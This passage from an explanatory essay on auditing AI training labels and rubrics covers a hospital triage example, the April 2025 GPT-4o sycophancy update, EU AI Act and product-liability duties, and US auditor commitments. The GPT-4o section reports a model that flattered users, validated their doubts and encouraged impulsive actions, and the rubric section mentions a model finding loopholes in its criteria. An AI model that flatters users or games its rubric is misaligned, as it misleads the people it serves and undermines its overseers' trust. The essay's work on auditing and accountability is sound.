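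The auditor can then run tests, starting with those that take the least work. To check whether the failure is real, the auditor tries to reproduce it on new cases and relabels a sample of the answer key. If a rubric was involved, grading the same answers with a stronger grader separates grading errors from gaps in the rubric. Retraining on corrected labels shows how the original labels affected the model. The most useful test for dividing responsibility between a developer and an annotation firm requires no retraining. Qualified people label the disputed items under the original instructions, without seeing the original labels. If they reproduce the supposed mistakes, the instructions were at fault.

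Suppose the auditor in the hospital case has two nurses relabel the training messages under better instructions, then retrains the model. Out of 200 new urgent messages, the original model misses 60 and the retrained model misses 40. Other nurses then label 200 disputed training messages under the original instructions. They choose "routine" for 170 of them, as the annotators did.

### How to word the finding

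"Annotator error caused the system to miss urgent messages" would be wrong about who erred and silent about the evidence. A better finding would read:

Retraining on labels that nurses wrote under revised instructions, instead of on the original labels, reduced missed urgent messages from 60 to 40 out of 200, a fall of 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 15). Nurses using the original instructions reproduced 170 of 200 disputed labels, so the instructions probably account for most of them.

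This names both sides of the comparison, so a reader can see that it measures the combined effect of new labels and new instructions. The interval comes from the 26 messages that only the original model missed and the 6 that only the retrained one missed. It accounts for chance in which messages were in the test, but not for variation between training runs. If a second run on the original labels missed 52 messages instead of 60, a large part of the improvement might be chance, so the auditor should repeat both kinds of training several times and report the spread.

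The auditor should say in a separate sentence, with its own evidence, whether anyone could have prevented the failure. That evidence might be that annotators had sent the developer 14 questions about chest symptoms and received no reply. Who must answer for the failure depends on contracts and law. If the auditor writes "responsible" without saying in which sense, readers have to guess.

### An auditor who can only send queries

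Many auditors can only send requests to a product and read the answers. This lets them show that a behaviour exists, estimate how often it occurs on a stated set of requests, and compare it with the company's published intentions.

Suppose a chatbot endorses false claims in 72 of 400 requests one week and 124 of 400 fresh requests the next. The rate rose from 18% to 31%, a difference of 13 points, give or take about 6. This supports the finding that the product changed, but it doesn't show why. New labels, a new reward, a different system prompt or a switch to another model could all produce the same numbers.

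If an auditor sends 300 independent requests and gets no bad answers, the true rate of bad answers on such requests could still be as high as 1%. Auditors who can only query the system also can't learn what staff knew before release, so they can't determine who could have prevented a failure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

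OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), divided the explanation among training, evaluation and the decision to release. The developer Simon Willison called the first post "relatively thin" but welcomed the second (Willison, 2025), comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

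The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and fresher data, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI believes user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and does not report a training run that removed only the new reward.

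Such a run would matter because, according to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself. The three changes it names can occur in eight combinations. Testing the old model, each change alone, and all three together covers five of these and leaves out every pair. So we can't tell from the account whether the ratings were enough to cause the problem or caused it only in combination with memory.

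The results of OpenAI's automated tests and small user trial had looked good, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

| OpenAI's claim | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| The model became more sycophantic | Yes, if they had saved answers from before and after the update |
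| The company's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy | Yes, because the document is public |
| A reward from user ratings weakened the main reward | No. They would need the training records, and runs with and without the new reward |
| Existing tests looked good and none measured sycophancy | No. They would need the internal test list and results |
| Testers had doubts, and the company launched anyway | Only with internal records or testimony from staff |

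Outsiders did have anecdotes. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, quotes an answer that called a user "divine and chosen" and complains that nobody outside can see how the model changes from day to day. But one quotation can't establish how often such answers occurred. Given the timetable, a tester who compared Saturday's answers with those from early Monday could also easily have credited retraining with an improvement that came from a new prompt.

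Some of the claims that outsiders can't check are more doubtful than others. The admission that managers overrode their testers is more believable because it counts against the company. The claim about user ratings is more convenient for the company because it makes users' preferences part of the cause.

Users who clicked the thumbs were supplying labels, though most would not have thought of it that way. Their clicks may have helped cause the failure, but the users couldn't see how OpenAI weighted those clicks and had no power over the release. The testers noticed something but apparently couldn't block the launch. The people who approved the launch could have prevented the harm whatever had gone wrong in training, so an auditor can decide who should answer for the incident without first settling how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI accepts that it was responsible for interpreting user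 feedback correctly.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These probably include the hospital's message sorter, since the Act lists emergency patient triage. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers to manage training, validation and test data suitably, including its annotation and labelling. They must also state what they assume the data measure. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", so one wrong label isn't automatically a breach.

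If a high-risk system involves no training, Article 10 covers only its test data. The rules on labelling would therefore probably not apply to a hand-indexed program such as IBP, even though its performance depended heavily on people's labels. They would apply if its reasoner were replaced with Naive Bayes, which learns from the same labels.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires developers to document labelling procedures, the origin of the data, the main classification choices and what the system is designed to optimise for. They must also describe changes over the system's lifetime and keep test reports signed and dated by the responsible people. These requirements overlap with much of the list above, but Annex IV doesn't mention annotator disagreement, rubric versions or the identity of a grader. An auditor would have to argue that these items fall under broader headings, such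 as labelling procedures or design choices.

Under Article 25, anyone who supplies tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and assistance the provider needs to comply, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* reproduces the passage of the Act that lists model training, testing and evaluation among the purposes of such supplies. The passage plausibly covers annotation firms and companies that sell rubrics, though it names neither. Article 25 exempts most free and open-source components.

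According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer also takes on the provider's duties when it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that retrains the message sorter on its own labels should therefore check whether it has become the provider.

These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and national oversight. They begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to the amended timetable in RGPD's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*. Separate documentation rules already apply to general-purpose models such as GPT-4o.

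The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, governs compensation. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The Directive expressly counts software as a product, and a component can be intangible. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the makers of both can be liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either.

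The maker of a component has a defence if the defect comes from the product's design or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave. An annotation firm in the hospital case would rely on this defence, and its best evidence would be the 170 labels that nurses reproduced under the original instructions. But it isn't clear that labels are a component, and courts will have to decide. The Directive's recitals exclude mere information from the definition of a product, and a set of labels is information that a developer builds into a model.

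Under the Directive, courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules reduce any advantage a developer might gain by keeping poor records. The Directive covers only certain kinds of harm, such as physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage and damage to private property, so flattery or bad advice that causes no such harm would not be enough for a claim.

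### The auditors American companies have promised

In the United States, the newest commitments are voluntary. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. In December the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

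- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor and announces a roadmap for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are in place, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* assigns the auditor to monitor model safety and describes controls meant to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could do that job without reading a label instruction or a rubric. None of the listed deadlines covers access to training records or publication of the results, so the contracts with the auditors will matter more than the hiring date. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety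 Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

### Does a detailed rubric make a developer more accountable?

An outsider can audit a rubric by reading its criteria, adding up the weights and testing each criterion. If a developer instead trains a medical assistant on human preferences alone and it learns to prefer long answers, nobody can trace that preference to a written criterion. Today in the Markets argues more generally that written rules and algorithms can be unfair but, unlike snap judgments, are at least "measurable and detectable".

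The same article describes "accountability sinks", arrangements that absorb blame. For instance, a hiring process lets a chief executive turn down a friend's nephew without offending the friend. A rubric can also absorb blame. When the assistant gives dangerous advice, the developer can say that physicians wrote the criteria. The physicians can say that they were judging individual answers, not designing a training method, and both can say that the model found a loophole. If another model wrote the rubric, there is no human author to question.

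Mahmoud and colleagues studied machine-written rubrics that mostly rewarded answers for including things. Their case suggests how to judge that defence. If physicians had written those rubrics one prompt at a time, each rubric might have looked reasonable to the physician who wrote it. The imbalance appears only when someone adds up the weights across thousands of prompts, and the developer has all the rubrics and the power to stop training. Blaming the physicians would hold them responsible for a problem they were poorly placed to see or stop.

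Authors are sometimes at fault. A physician who writes a wrong dose into a criterion should answer for the error, which the developer may lack the expertise to catch. The developer should still answer for letting one person's unchecked criterion shape a medical product.

A rubric makes a developer more accountable when outsiders, or at least an auditor, can see the rubric's versions, weights, grader and approvals. If the developer discloses only that experts wrote it, the rubric's detail mostly helps the developer. An auditor should then ask who had the authority to change the rubric, and whether anyone compared the model's answers with and without it before release.
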